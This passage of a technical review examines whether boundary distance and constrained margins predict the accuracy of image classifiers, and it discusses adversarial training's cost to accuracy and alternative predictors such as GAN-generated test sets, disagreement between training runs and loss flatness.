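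These pictures suggest that, with only three to eight directions available, the search mostly measures how large a broad change in brightness, colour or layout must be to alter the network's prediction, rather than the distance to another class along the manifold. A photograph of a dog with a darkened corner, for example, is still a photograph of a dog. New photographs often differ from training photographs in these respects, so tolerance of such changes could plausibly predict accuracy even if the path never leads to a realistic image of another class.

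### Where the measure fails

Constrained margins do worst on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation is 0.67 for networks with batch normalisation that have the same basic design and use the same images. Small differences in accuracy make Oxford Pets and Fashion-MNIST hard, but they cannot explain this result, because accuracy ranges from 25% to 67% among the networks without batch normalisation. Plain distance and margins measured at the first hidden layer both do better on this task.

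This task is also unusual in how many components work best. Two to five are best on the other three development tasks, but here the first-order version keeps improving as components are added, up to a correlation of 0.40 at 270 components. Mouton does not know why. He could not check whether batch normalisation matters on the other tasks, because the PGDL organisers had merged it into the networks' weights and no longer knew which of those tasks had used it.

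Another problem is that networks of different depths can have the same constrained margin but different accuracies. In the CIFAR-10 task, networks with two convolutional layers follow one trend of accuracy against constrained margin, and networks with six follow another. The granulated coefficient for depth is still fairly high on this task, at 0.79, but the two trends aren't visible in it because it measures only the order within pairs. A weaker split appears in several other tasks. Comparisons between networks of equal depth are therefore safer.

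Mouton notes that on the three weakest tasks no network combined a large constrained margin with poor accuracy, or a small one with high accuracy. He suggests that a larger margin may always be beneficial. A correlation of 0.23 means about 38% of pairs of networks are in the wrong order, so his suggestion applies at best to the extremes.

He also describes a hypothetical dataset in which the directions of greatest variation are unrelated to the class. The first feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and every other feature is noise with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right, and its plain boundary distance is 1. But the first principal component is a noise direction, and moving along it never changes the label. The constrained margin is therefore enormous and doesn't measure how far apart the classes are.

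This shows that a constrained margin need not measure class separation, but it might still rank networks correctly. For example, suppose there is just one noise feature, $x_2$, and two classifiers have the scores $x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $x_1 + 0.03x_2$, where a positive score means the first class. The first classifier mislabels 2.3% of new samples and the second only 0.04%. At $(1, 0)$, the plain distances are both 1.00 to two decimals, but the constrained margins are 20 and 33. The more accurate classifier has the larger constrained margin because it responds less to the noise. The measure would miss a difference in how two classifiers use the first feature, such as one placing its boundary much closer to one of the classes.

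### A distance suited to the data

Mouton concludes that boundary distance can predict accuracy only when the *metric*, the rule for measuring length, suits the data. Restricting the search amounts to using a metric in which movement along the chosen components has its ordinary length and movement in any other direction is infinitely long. The checks on CIFAR-10 and Oxford Flowers support this conclusion, since the same networks and images gave good, useless or reversed rankings depending on the directions allowed.

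This rule is crude because it treats the fifth component as fully relevant and the sixth as irrelevant, and uses the same straight directions for every image. Realistic changes rarely follow fixed directions. Rotating a letter changes different pixels depending on the letter and its position, and a long step in any fixed direction eventually produces unrealistic images, such as ghostly boots. A generator like that of Stutz and colleagues can follow a curved manifold, but it may be inaccurate. Mouton considers a better approximation of the manifold the natural next step, but says it is unclear how to combine one with the first-order estimate or DeepFool.

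He suspects that hidden margins succeed for a similar reason. The early layers may filter out irrelevant variation, so that ordinary length in their representations matches realistic change more closely. He did not test this, or whether enlarging constrained margins during training improves accuracy. Such an improvement would be stronger evidence than a correlation. Earlier training methods that enlarged plain or hidden margins did not significantly improve test accuracy.

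No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ranking test with constrained margins on larger networks, or with a curved approximation of the manifold. The fragility check that Zhang and Louis recommend would also be worth running, because the contrast between the two CINIC-10 tasks is unexplained.

Recent work still measures distance by direction. Paiton and colleagues sample directions within subspaces built from adversarial perturbations. *Neural Expansion* sorts directions by how strongly the network's last hidden layer responds to them. In an MNIST network, the average distance over these directions rose from about 7 after one epoch to 11.5 after 50. Distances grew in directions where the response was weak but shrank where it was strong.

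Plain boundary distance depends mainly on the directions in which the network responds strongly, so it can fall even as the network becomes more tolerant of changes in most other directions. This may be why Mickisch and colleagues saw distances shrink during training as accuracy improved. But choosing directions by the network's response, rather than by variation in the data, gives every network its own set of directions. Distances are also likely to be long in directions where the response is weak, whether or not real images vary that way.

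## Are networks that resist perturbations more accurate?

Networks that resist perturbations are usually not more accurate on photographs. Adversarial training can move the decision boundary several times farther from the images, but it typically lowers test accuracy by several percentage points. In most of the earlier comparisons, differences in distance were a by-product of choices such as width or batch size. Adversarial training increases the distance on purpose, so it is a more direct test of whether greater distance improves accuracy.

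### Adversarial training as a test of cause

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, look for the perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes several steps that increase the loss and pulls the image back whenever it strays farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
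3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels.

If adversarial training works perfectly, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less changes the label the network assigns to any training image, so every training image is more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training.

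If a larger distance were enough to make a network more accurate, adversarially trained networks should make fewer errors on new images. A drop in accuracy would refute that claim, but distance could still help. Adversarial training also changes the training images and the shape of the boundary, and harm from those changes could outweigh any benefit from distance.

### What happens to accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with perturbations of different $\ell_2$ lengths:

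| Length of training perturbations | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attacks of that length | Ordinary network under the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | – |
| 0.08 | 91.8% | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| 0.31 | 88.4% | 68.7% | 8.8% |
| 1.25 | 75.8% | 39.8% | 3.3% |

Part of the drop could be because the networks never trained on unperturbed images. When half of each batch was unperturbed, test accuracy at the largest length rose from 75.8% to 81.7%, but accuracy under attack fell. Test accuracy was still more than ten points lower than with ordinary training.

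The lower accuracy is mostly a failure to generalise, not a failure to fit the training data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 99.8% |
| Test accuracy | 93.8% | 83.5% |
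| Training accuracy under attack | 0% | 93.5% |
| Test accuracy under attack | 0% | 43.5% |

Both networks fit their training images almost perfectly, as the PGDL networks do, but the one with the larger distances has the larger generalisation gap. The adversarially trained network's boundary is also far from most training images but not from most test images. Average distance over the training set, the usual predictor, would therefore be especially misleading here.

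Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, measured the distances directly, using DeepFool on CIFAR-10. An ordinary 18-layer residual network had a mean $\ell_2$ distance of 0.18 and a test accuracy of 95%. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations raised the distance to 0.66 and lowered the accuracy to 91%. The same kind of training raised the distance for a 50-layer network from 0.17 to 1.37.

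Another of their 18-layer networks, trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, had a mean distance of only 0.10, yet it withstood attacks much better than the ordinary network. Garaev and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the DeepFool measure. Weak attacks may be a better explanation, because they can easily miss nearby errors. DeepFool is unlikely to have produced a value that is too small, since a search can only overestimate the distance.

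Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found a test accuracy of 99.4% after adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5, against 99.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy dropped to 97.8% only at a length of 2.5. Adversarial training also improved accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the perturbed images act as extra training data, from which the network learns to ignore changes that a good classifier should ignore.

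### How a more accurate classifier can be easier to fool

Tsipras and colleagues give an artificial dataset in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each sample has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each sample also has many weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. For example, there could be 3,600 weak features with $\eta = 0.05$. Each weak feature would then have the same sign as the label only about 52% of the time.

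One classifier adds up the weak features and predicts the sign of the total. For a sample with label $+1$, the total has mean $3600 \times 0.05 = 180$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{3600} = 60$. It has the wrong sign only if it falls three standard deviations below its mean, so the classifier is 99.9% accurate. But lowering every weak feature by 0.05 brings a typical total of 180 to zero, so the typical $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 0.05.

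A second classifier uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate. Its decision boundary is at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1, because the strong feature has to move from 1 to 0. This classifier is less accurate than the first, but its boundary is 20 times as far away.

No cleverer classifier avoids the conflict. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can turn a mean of $+0.05$ into $-0.05$, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class. Consider a classifier with 99% accuracy:

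1. In 5% of samples the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with what the weak features indicate. The classifier can make errors on at most 1% of all samples, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases.
2. In the other 95%, the attacker flips the weak features. Each attacked sample now looks just like a natural sample of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
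3. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it again sides with the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and is now wrong.

Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier has an error rate of $\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

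However, the conflict depends on the norm. In $\ell_2$, the typical distance is $180/60 = 3$ for the classifier that adds up the weak features and still 1 for the other classifier, so the more accurate classifier has the larger distance. Most work on predicting accuracy uses $\ell_2$, and this dataset supports the claim for that norm. The example therefore cannot by itself explain why training on $\ell_2$ perturbations lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theorems on accurate networks with small distances cover $\ell_2$, but they do not prove a conflict, because an equally accurate network with large distances exists in the same setting.

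Real images seem to contain weak but useful features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more and more pixels, starting with the most strongly correlated, accuracy rose past some point while robustness fell.

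Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe an experiment on ImageNet photographs in which researchers perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, labeled it as that class, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified a fair share of unmodified test images correctly, which it could have done only by using patterns in the perturbations.

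Dividing features into strong and weak ones is probably too simple. Garaev and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images from the features it responds to, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. If weak features were the only cause of small distances, the new network should have resisted attacks about as well as the original. But under one $\ell_\infty$ attack, the new network was 17% accurate, compared with 54% for the original.

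### Do more accurate ImageNet networks have smaller distances?

An early and often-cited comparison used networks that people had designed for accuracy alone. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (56.9% accurate) to NASNet (82.7%). They fitted this formula for the $\ell_\infty$ length of the perturbations:

$$\text{length} = 0.062 + 0.029 \,\ln(\text{error rate}).$$

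It gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Su and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness clearly trade off.

The formula is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it was fitted to only six of the 18 networks, those on the "Pareto frontier". A network is on this frontier if no other network beats it on both accuracy and distance. Along such a frontier, higher accuracy comes with a smaller distance by definition, so the fitted line would slope the same way even if the two were unrelated among the 18 networks. One network off the frontier, a small MobileNet, was only 59.1% accurate and still among the easiest to fool. The formula also cannot hold much beyond the networks it was fitted to, since it predicts a distance of zero at 88% accuracy.

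The lengths also differ from the usual boundary distance, because each attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, while boundary distance is measured to the closest class. A network could be hard to push towards a random class but have a boundary with a similar class very close to the input.

Su and colleagues also found that architecture mattered more than size. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks had slightly larger $\ell_\infty$ lengths. The deeper ResNets were also more accurate, at 75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8% for 50, 101 and 152 layers. This suggests that distance may rise with accuracy among similar networks even when it does not across different designs.

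### The geometry of the boundary after adversarial training

The study by Paiton and colleagues measures the boundary in many directions, not just at its closest point. It compares two architectures on CIFAR-10, a 50-layer residual network and a wider one with 70 layers, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The 100 test images include ten from each class, and all the networks classify them correctly. The method has four steps:

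1. Search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, keeping pixel values valid.
2. Search for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50.
3. Choose 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span, and find the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving an interval.
4. At points on the boundary, calculate how sharply it bends in each direction.

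For the 50-layer networks, the appendix lists accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Dividing by the accuracy on unmodified images gives the number of the 100 images that lie farther than each length from the boundary:

| $\ell_2$ length | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The median distance is therefore a little over 0.1 with ordinary training and between 0.5 and 1 with adversarial training. Accuracy on the whole test set was 95.3% with ordinary training and 90.8% with adversarial training, so the network with much larger distances made almost twice as many errors.

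The boundary is usually close to an image in several directions. In the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images had at least ten perturbations at right angles to one another, none longer than 0.25, that each changed the label. In directions between these, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions. They conclude that the boundary stays close to images throughout large subspaces, though a 50-dimensional subspace has less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image.

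Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, both near the images and between pairs of test images. The first-order estimate assumes a flat boundary, so its error probably differs between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This makes it riskier to use the estimate to compare the two groups.

The two ordinary networks had very similar distances. The wider of the two adversarially trained networks had larger distances than the other, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that training method affects distance and curvature far more than architecture or test accuracy does. The evidence is strong for training method but weaker for test accuracy, because four networks with one training run each cannot show how distance varies with accuracy when the training method stays the same. The networks also use designs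 and training recipes from 2020 or earlier, so they do not represent the best current methods.

Their MNIST networks are a clearer case of distance failing to predict test accuracy. Ordinary and adversarial training gave almost the same test accuracy, 98.59% and 98.56%. Under attacks of length 2, accuracy fell to 1.8% for the ordinarily trained network but only to 69% for the adversarially trained one.

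### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Yang and colleagues argue that it is not, because images of different classes are far apart. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label:

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
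| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "fish". The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

They prove that if any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than $r$. This classifier picks the class of the nearest possible image. It works because a perturbation shorter than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. On CIFAR-10, the measured separation would allow an $r$ of 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

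The theorem shows that a classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. Building it requires knowing every possible image of each class, whereas a network has to learn from 50,000 images.

Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the two classes in the artificial dataset overlap, because normally distributed features can take any value, whereas real image classes are separate. The classes do overlap, but measuring distances in a finite sample would not reveal it, because two random samples differ widely in at least one of the 3,600 weak features. Among 50,000 samples, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 3.9 apart in $\ell_\infty$, or 39 times the perturbation of 0.1 that defeats every highly accurate classifier. The artificial dataset would therefore pass the separation test that Yang and colleagues use, so passing it does not show that real images are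 free of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

A better argument is that people recognise objects well and seem much less susceptible to these perturbations, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle patterns that machines use. If so, a network that used the same patterns as people might score slightly lower on a benchmark without being worse at recognising objects.

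#### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute part of the loss in accuracy to limited training data. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), they found that the gap in test error between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. In their artificial example, ordinary training fits a straight line, which takes only a few labelled points, while robust training has to fit a staircase with a flat step around each point. Getting every step right takes examples along the whole line.

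This suggests a remedy called robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a new network then trains robustly on both these and the original labelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this eliminates the tradeoff in linear regression. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images, robust self-training gave higher test accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than plain adversarial training, for every size of labelled training set tested.

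If too little data were the whole problem, the loss of accuracy should eventually disappear as data are added. The explanation based on weak features predicts that it can persist, and in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues it remains even with unlimited data. The CIFAR-10 result shows that data matter, but it is an improvement over plain adversarial training and doesn't show that the accuracy of ordinary training can be matched. Both explanations could therefore be partly right.

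#### Different training

Another possibility is that adversarial training may be wasteful because it requires the same distance from the decision boundary for every image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images that a CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. They then trained networks using weaker perturbations, or none, for these images only. Robustness hardly changed, while test accuracy varied with the perturbation strength and improved at a suitable one. Weakening the perturbations for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

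Pushing the boundary away from the images closest to it seems to reduce accuracy and bring little benefit. Wang and colleagues propose a method that uses weaker perturbations for these images and adds a penalty that makes the network's predictions change more evenly between altered versions of an image. They report that it balances test accuracy and robustness better than four standard methods and 14 recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This comparison among robust methods does not show that larger distances raise accuracy above that of ordinary training.

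The direction of the perturbations may matter too, since Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training could lower test error.

### Comparing networks trained in the same way

Distance predicts accuracy poorly across networks trained with different methods. It could still predict accuracy among networks trained with the same method, because the method's shared effect can't explain differences between them. Yang and colleagues' experiments with dropout allow a rough check. They trained networks with and without dropout, using three robust methods on two datasets. One of the methods, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the prediction within the allowed distance. They set the weight of this penalty, $\beta$, to 3 or 6. Their robust self-training used only labelled images.

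Dividing accuracy under attack by test accuracy gives the share of correctly classified test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This roughly measures how many of them lie farther than 0.031 from the boundary. Accuracy under attack cannot measure distance here on its own, because it rises automatically when a network classifies more images correctly.

| | Test accuracy, without → with dropout | Share that withstands attack, without → with dropout |
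|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 59% → 62% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.4% → 95.2% | 56% → 58% |
| SVHN, TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 91.9% → 94.1% | 59% → 66% |
| SVHN, TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 91.8% → 93.5% | 63% → 68% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 52% → 51% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.9% → 85.5% | 50% → 47% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 85.6% → 86.4% | 55% → 57% |
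| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.5% → 84.7% | 58% → 62% |

Dropout raised test accuracy in all eight comparisons, and the share also rose in six of them. This modestly supports using distance within one method. But all eight comparisons vary the same setting, and on PGDL, where every network had ordinary training, distance mispredicted test accuracy in many other ways.

Networks trained by "the same method" must also have been trained on perturbations of the same size. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.08, 0.31 and 1.25, and their test accuracies were 91.8%, 88.4% and 75.8% respectively. Longer training perturbations should give larger distances to the decision boundary, so ranking these three networks by distance would probably put them in the reverse order of their accuracy.

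## How does the distance compare with other estimates of accuracy?

The simplest way to estimate a network's accuracy is to test it on labelled images it did not train on. With 1,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000} \approx 0.0095$, or 0.95 percentage points. About 19 in 20 such test sets would give a result between 88.1% and 91.9%. The test needs one pass through the network per image and no gradients. It also gives an accuracy directly, whereas an average distance only ranks networks until someone uses networks of known accuracy to fit a formula that converts distance to accuracy.

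### How many test images is a distance worth?

A small test set misranks two networks when its sampling error outweighs their true difference in accuracy. We can therefore roughly estimate how many test images would rank the PGDL networks as well as a distance does. The calculation below assumes that the accuracies in each task are spread evenly over their range and that each network has its own random test set.

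| Task | Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ | Test images with the same $\tau$ | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain distance | 0.68 | about 80 | 73,257 |
| SVHN | Constrained margin | 0.87 | about 600 | 73,257 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constrained margin | 0.80 | about 500 | 50,000 |
| Oxford Flowers | Constrained margin | 0.80 | about 1,000 | 2,040 |

Plain distance does best on SVHN, but even there, testing a network on about 80 labelled images would work as well. Matching constrained margins, which search for the boundary only in the directions in which the training images vary most, would take more images. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, you would have to set aside about 1% of the training images, and on Oxford Flowers about half. Testing all the networks on the same images would lower these numbers somewhat, because networks tend to mislabel the same images.

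A predictor that needs no test data could help when labelled images are scarce, as in Oxford Flowers. It could also help when a network has already trained on every labelled image and retraining it with some held out would take too much compute. In an automated search, it would avoid reusing one small test set so often that the search starts to favour designs that do well on it by chance.

### Other measures on PGDL

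Several other measures also use only the network and its training data. The table gives their CMI on the four tasks that decided the PGDL contest.

| Measure | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, augmented | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained margins | 30.5 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 51.5 | 27.0 |
| Perturbation response curves | 40.1 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Clustering with mixed samples | 44.0 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
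| Margins on mixed samples | 11.5 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy on synthetic images | – | – | 30.3 | 33.5 | – |

Mouton and Theunissen give a mean of 23.6 for perturbation response curves, but that is the mean over all eight tasks. Mouton later gave the correct figure of 24.2.

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues introduced perturbation response curves in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021). They blend each training image with another one, increase the second image's share from zero to a half, and record how the network's accuracy falls. Their Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, measures how far the network falls short of an ideal one whose accuracy never drops. A lower score predicts better generalisation. Suppose two networks both drop to 60% accuracy at an equal blend. If the first declines steadily from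 the start, its Gi-score is 0.13, and if the second declines only over the second half of the range, its Gi-score is 0.03.

The table's version combines the accuracy at an equal blend with the Gi-score for images of the same class. Schiff and colleagues chose this combination for its average score over all eight tasks, so its score on the contest tasks is somewhat optimistic.

Natekar and Sharma won the contest with the clustering measure. It uses the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class in a hidden layer with the distance between class centres. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the index is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$. They multiply the index by the network's error rate on equal blends of two training images from the same class. Their margins on mixed samples are hidden margins measured on such blends.

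Constrained margins have the highest mean, but the lead is small and depends on one task. Without the 32 augmented CIFAR-10 networks, the means would be 18.9 for constrained margins, 21.2 for perturbation response curves and 21.9 for clustering. The gap between the full means of 27.0 and 24.2 is also small in terms of pairs ordered correctly. A measure that ordered 80% of the pairs correctly in every group would have a CMI of about 28, and one that ordered 78% correctly would have about 24.

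Constrained margins seem less dependent on the tasks used to develop them than some rival measures are. Their mean CMI was 29.3 on the four development tasks and 27.0 on the contest tasks. The score of the contest's runner-up, which measured resistance to changes such as flips and crops, fell from 39.0 to 10.2. According to Mouton, the organisers attributed such drops to differences between the tasks, because a change that suits one dataset may not suit another.

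### A synthetic test set

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021, *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*) predict a classifier's test accuracy by measuring its accuracy on artificial images, which replace the missing test set. The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on the same images as the classifier. A GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator makes each image for a chosen class, and that class is the image's label.

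On the six PGDL tasks where Zhang and colleagues applied this method, its mean CMI was 44.6, against 30.3 for constrained margins. On the two contest tasks among the six, the means were nearly equal, at 31.9 and 32.5. They also tested the method on the three pools of networks from the 2018 study that fitted a formula to hidden margins. On held-out networks, the method's $R^2$ was 0.995, 0.92 and 0.99, compared with 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 for the formula. The method still requires fitting two numbers to networks of known accuracy, but even without that fit, accuracy on synthetic images had an $R^2$ of about 0.93 or more in every pool.

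The method also worked across architectures. For CIFAR-10 classifiers that included VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet networks, $\tau$ was 0.85. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.80.

These results are surprising because GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the synthetic images were closer to the real test images than the training images were, when compared using the features of well-trained classifiers. They know of no theory that fully explains this.

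The method would have been most useful on tasks with few training images, but standard GAN training did not work well on two such tasks, Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, so Zhang and colleagues left them out. Mouton adds that accuracy on generated images does not identify any property of the network that makes it generalise. This limitation matters for explaining generalisation, but much less for choosing a network.

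### Disagreement between training runs

Training the same network design twice from different random starts gives two slightly different decision boundaries. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, measure how often two such networks label a new image differently, and call this the variability of the decision boundary. Measuring it requires new images but no labels, so they used 100,000 synthetic images per dataset.

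If the share is $v$, they prove that the average error rate of the networks is at least $1 - \sqrt{1 - v}$. With 10% disagreement, the error rate must be at least 5.1%, because whenever two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since networks that label every image "cat" never disagree but are wrong on every image of anything else.

For trained networks, however, the relationship was strong. Lei and colleagues trained 50 convolutional and residual designs of different widths and depths, five times each, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Designs with lower variability had higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in size on both datasets. (One passage calls the correlation positive, but the abstract and the other experiments make clear that it is negative.)

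Variability also correctly indicates whether accuracy rises or falls in two cases where boundary distance does not. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images but lowers accuracy, and Lei and colleagues found that it raises variability. During ordinary training, variability and test error fell together, whereas Mickisch and colleagues had found that distances shrank as accuracy improved. When 20% of the labels were wrong, variability and test error both fell, rose and fell again during training.

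The drawback is that each design has to be trained several times. The result also applies to a way of training, so it cannot be used to tell which of the five finished networks is the most accurate.

### Flatness of the loss

Another geometric measure concerns the network's weights instead of its inputs. A solution is "flat" if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss and "sharp" if they raise it a lot. Researchers have long suspected that flat solutions generalise better, partly because training with small batches tends to produce both flatter solutions and lower test error.

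The evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation is disputed, as Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. Rescaling the layers can change simple measures of sharpness without changing any prediction, and hidden margins have the same problem. Other studies found that sharpness often reflects the training settings more than how well the network generalises.

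Walter and colleagues use a version that multiplies the curvature of the loss by the size of the weights, measured at the network's last layer. For one sample it is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \Big(\sum_j \hat y_j (1 - \hat y_j)\Big)\Big(\sum_i \phi_i^2\Big),$$

where $w$ contains the last layer's weights, $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, and $\phi_i$ are the features that enter the layer. A small $\kappa$ means a flat loss. With two classes, raising the probability of the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.99 reduces the middle factor from 0.48 to 0.02. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake looks just as flat as a confident correct answer.

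Flatness provably limits how much a small perturbation of the input can raise the loss. But the bound also contains a term that does not depend on $\kappa$, so making the loss flatter enlarges the guaranteed region only up to a point.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the same limit. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors between 0.25 and 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around the images. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the path of an attack and then rose suddenly. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not move the decision boundary, so flatness can change greatly while boundary distance stays the same.

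They also measured sharpness as stronger attacks moved images across the boundary. Sharpness peaked near the boundary and then fell almost to zero, although the loss kept rising. The perturbed images ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. Flatness therefore implies that the loss is stable close to a sample, but not that the network resists larger perturbations or that its prediction is correct. These experiments concern robustness, so they do not settle whether flatness predicts accuracy on unperturbed images.

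### Unlabelled images from a changed source

Test accuracy, as defined so far, assumes that new images come from the same kind of source as the training images. But the source often changes, for example when a camera is replaced, and nobody has labelled the new images yet. *Suitability Filter* (2025) calls estimating accuracy on such data unsupervised accuracy estimation, or AutoEval. Unlike the PGDL measures, methods for this task can use the new images.

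Importance weighting estimates accuracy from older labelled images, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If night scenes rise from 10% to 50% of the images, they count for half of the estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this method assumes an input's chance of belonging to each class has not changed. The paper adds that most research on these estimators makes strong assumptions about what has changed.

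The confidence-threshold method also uses labelled images to set the threshold. If a network is 90% accurate on them, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of its predictions exceed, say 0.7. If 75% of its predictions on the new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is too high if the network makes confident mistakes on the new images.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, retrain the network instead:

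1. Label the new images with the network's own predictions.
2. Return to the pretrained weights from which the network started, and train a fresh copy on these images and labels.
3. Train another copy in the same way on an equal number of original training images, and compute the distance between the two copies' weights.

A larger distance predicts a higher error rate. The tests used CIFAR images with 18 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise, at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-100, the average $R^2$ was 0.97 for the distance and 0.94 for confidence thresholds. On a text task, where a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, $R^2$ was 0.60 for the distance and 0.52 for confidence thresholds. The distance's advantage came mainly from the most damaged images, on which confidence methods often predicted too few errors. The method needs about 1,000 new images. With only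 100, $R^2$ on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.47.

Yu and colleagues use a linear model to explain why methods that use only a model's outputs can miss its errors. Suppose a feature is zero in every training image, so the trained model gives it no weight. If this feature varies in the new images and affects the correct answer, the model makes errors. Its outputs are the same as if the feature were still zero, so no calculation based on them can detect the change.

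These $R^2$ values are not comparable with those for hidden margins, because Yu and colleagues predict the error of one network on many test sets, whereas the margin studies compare many networks on one test set.

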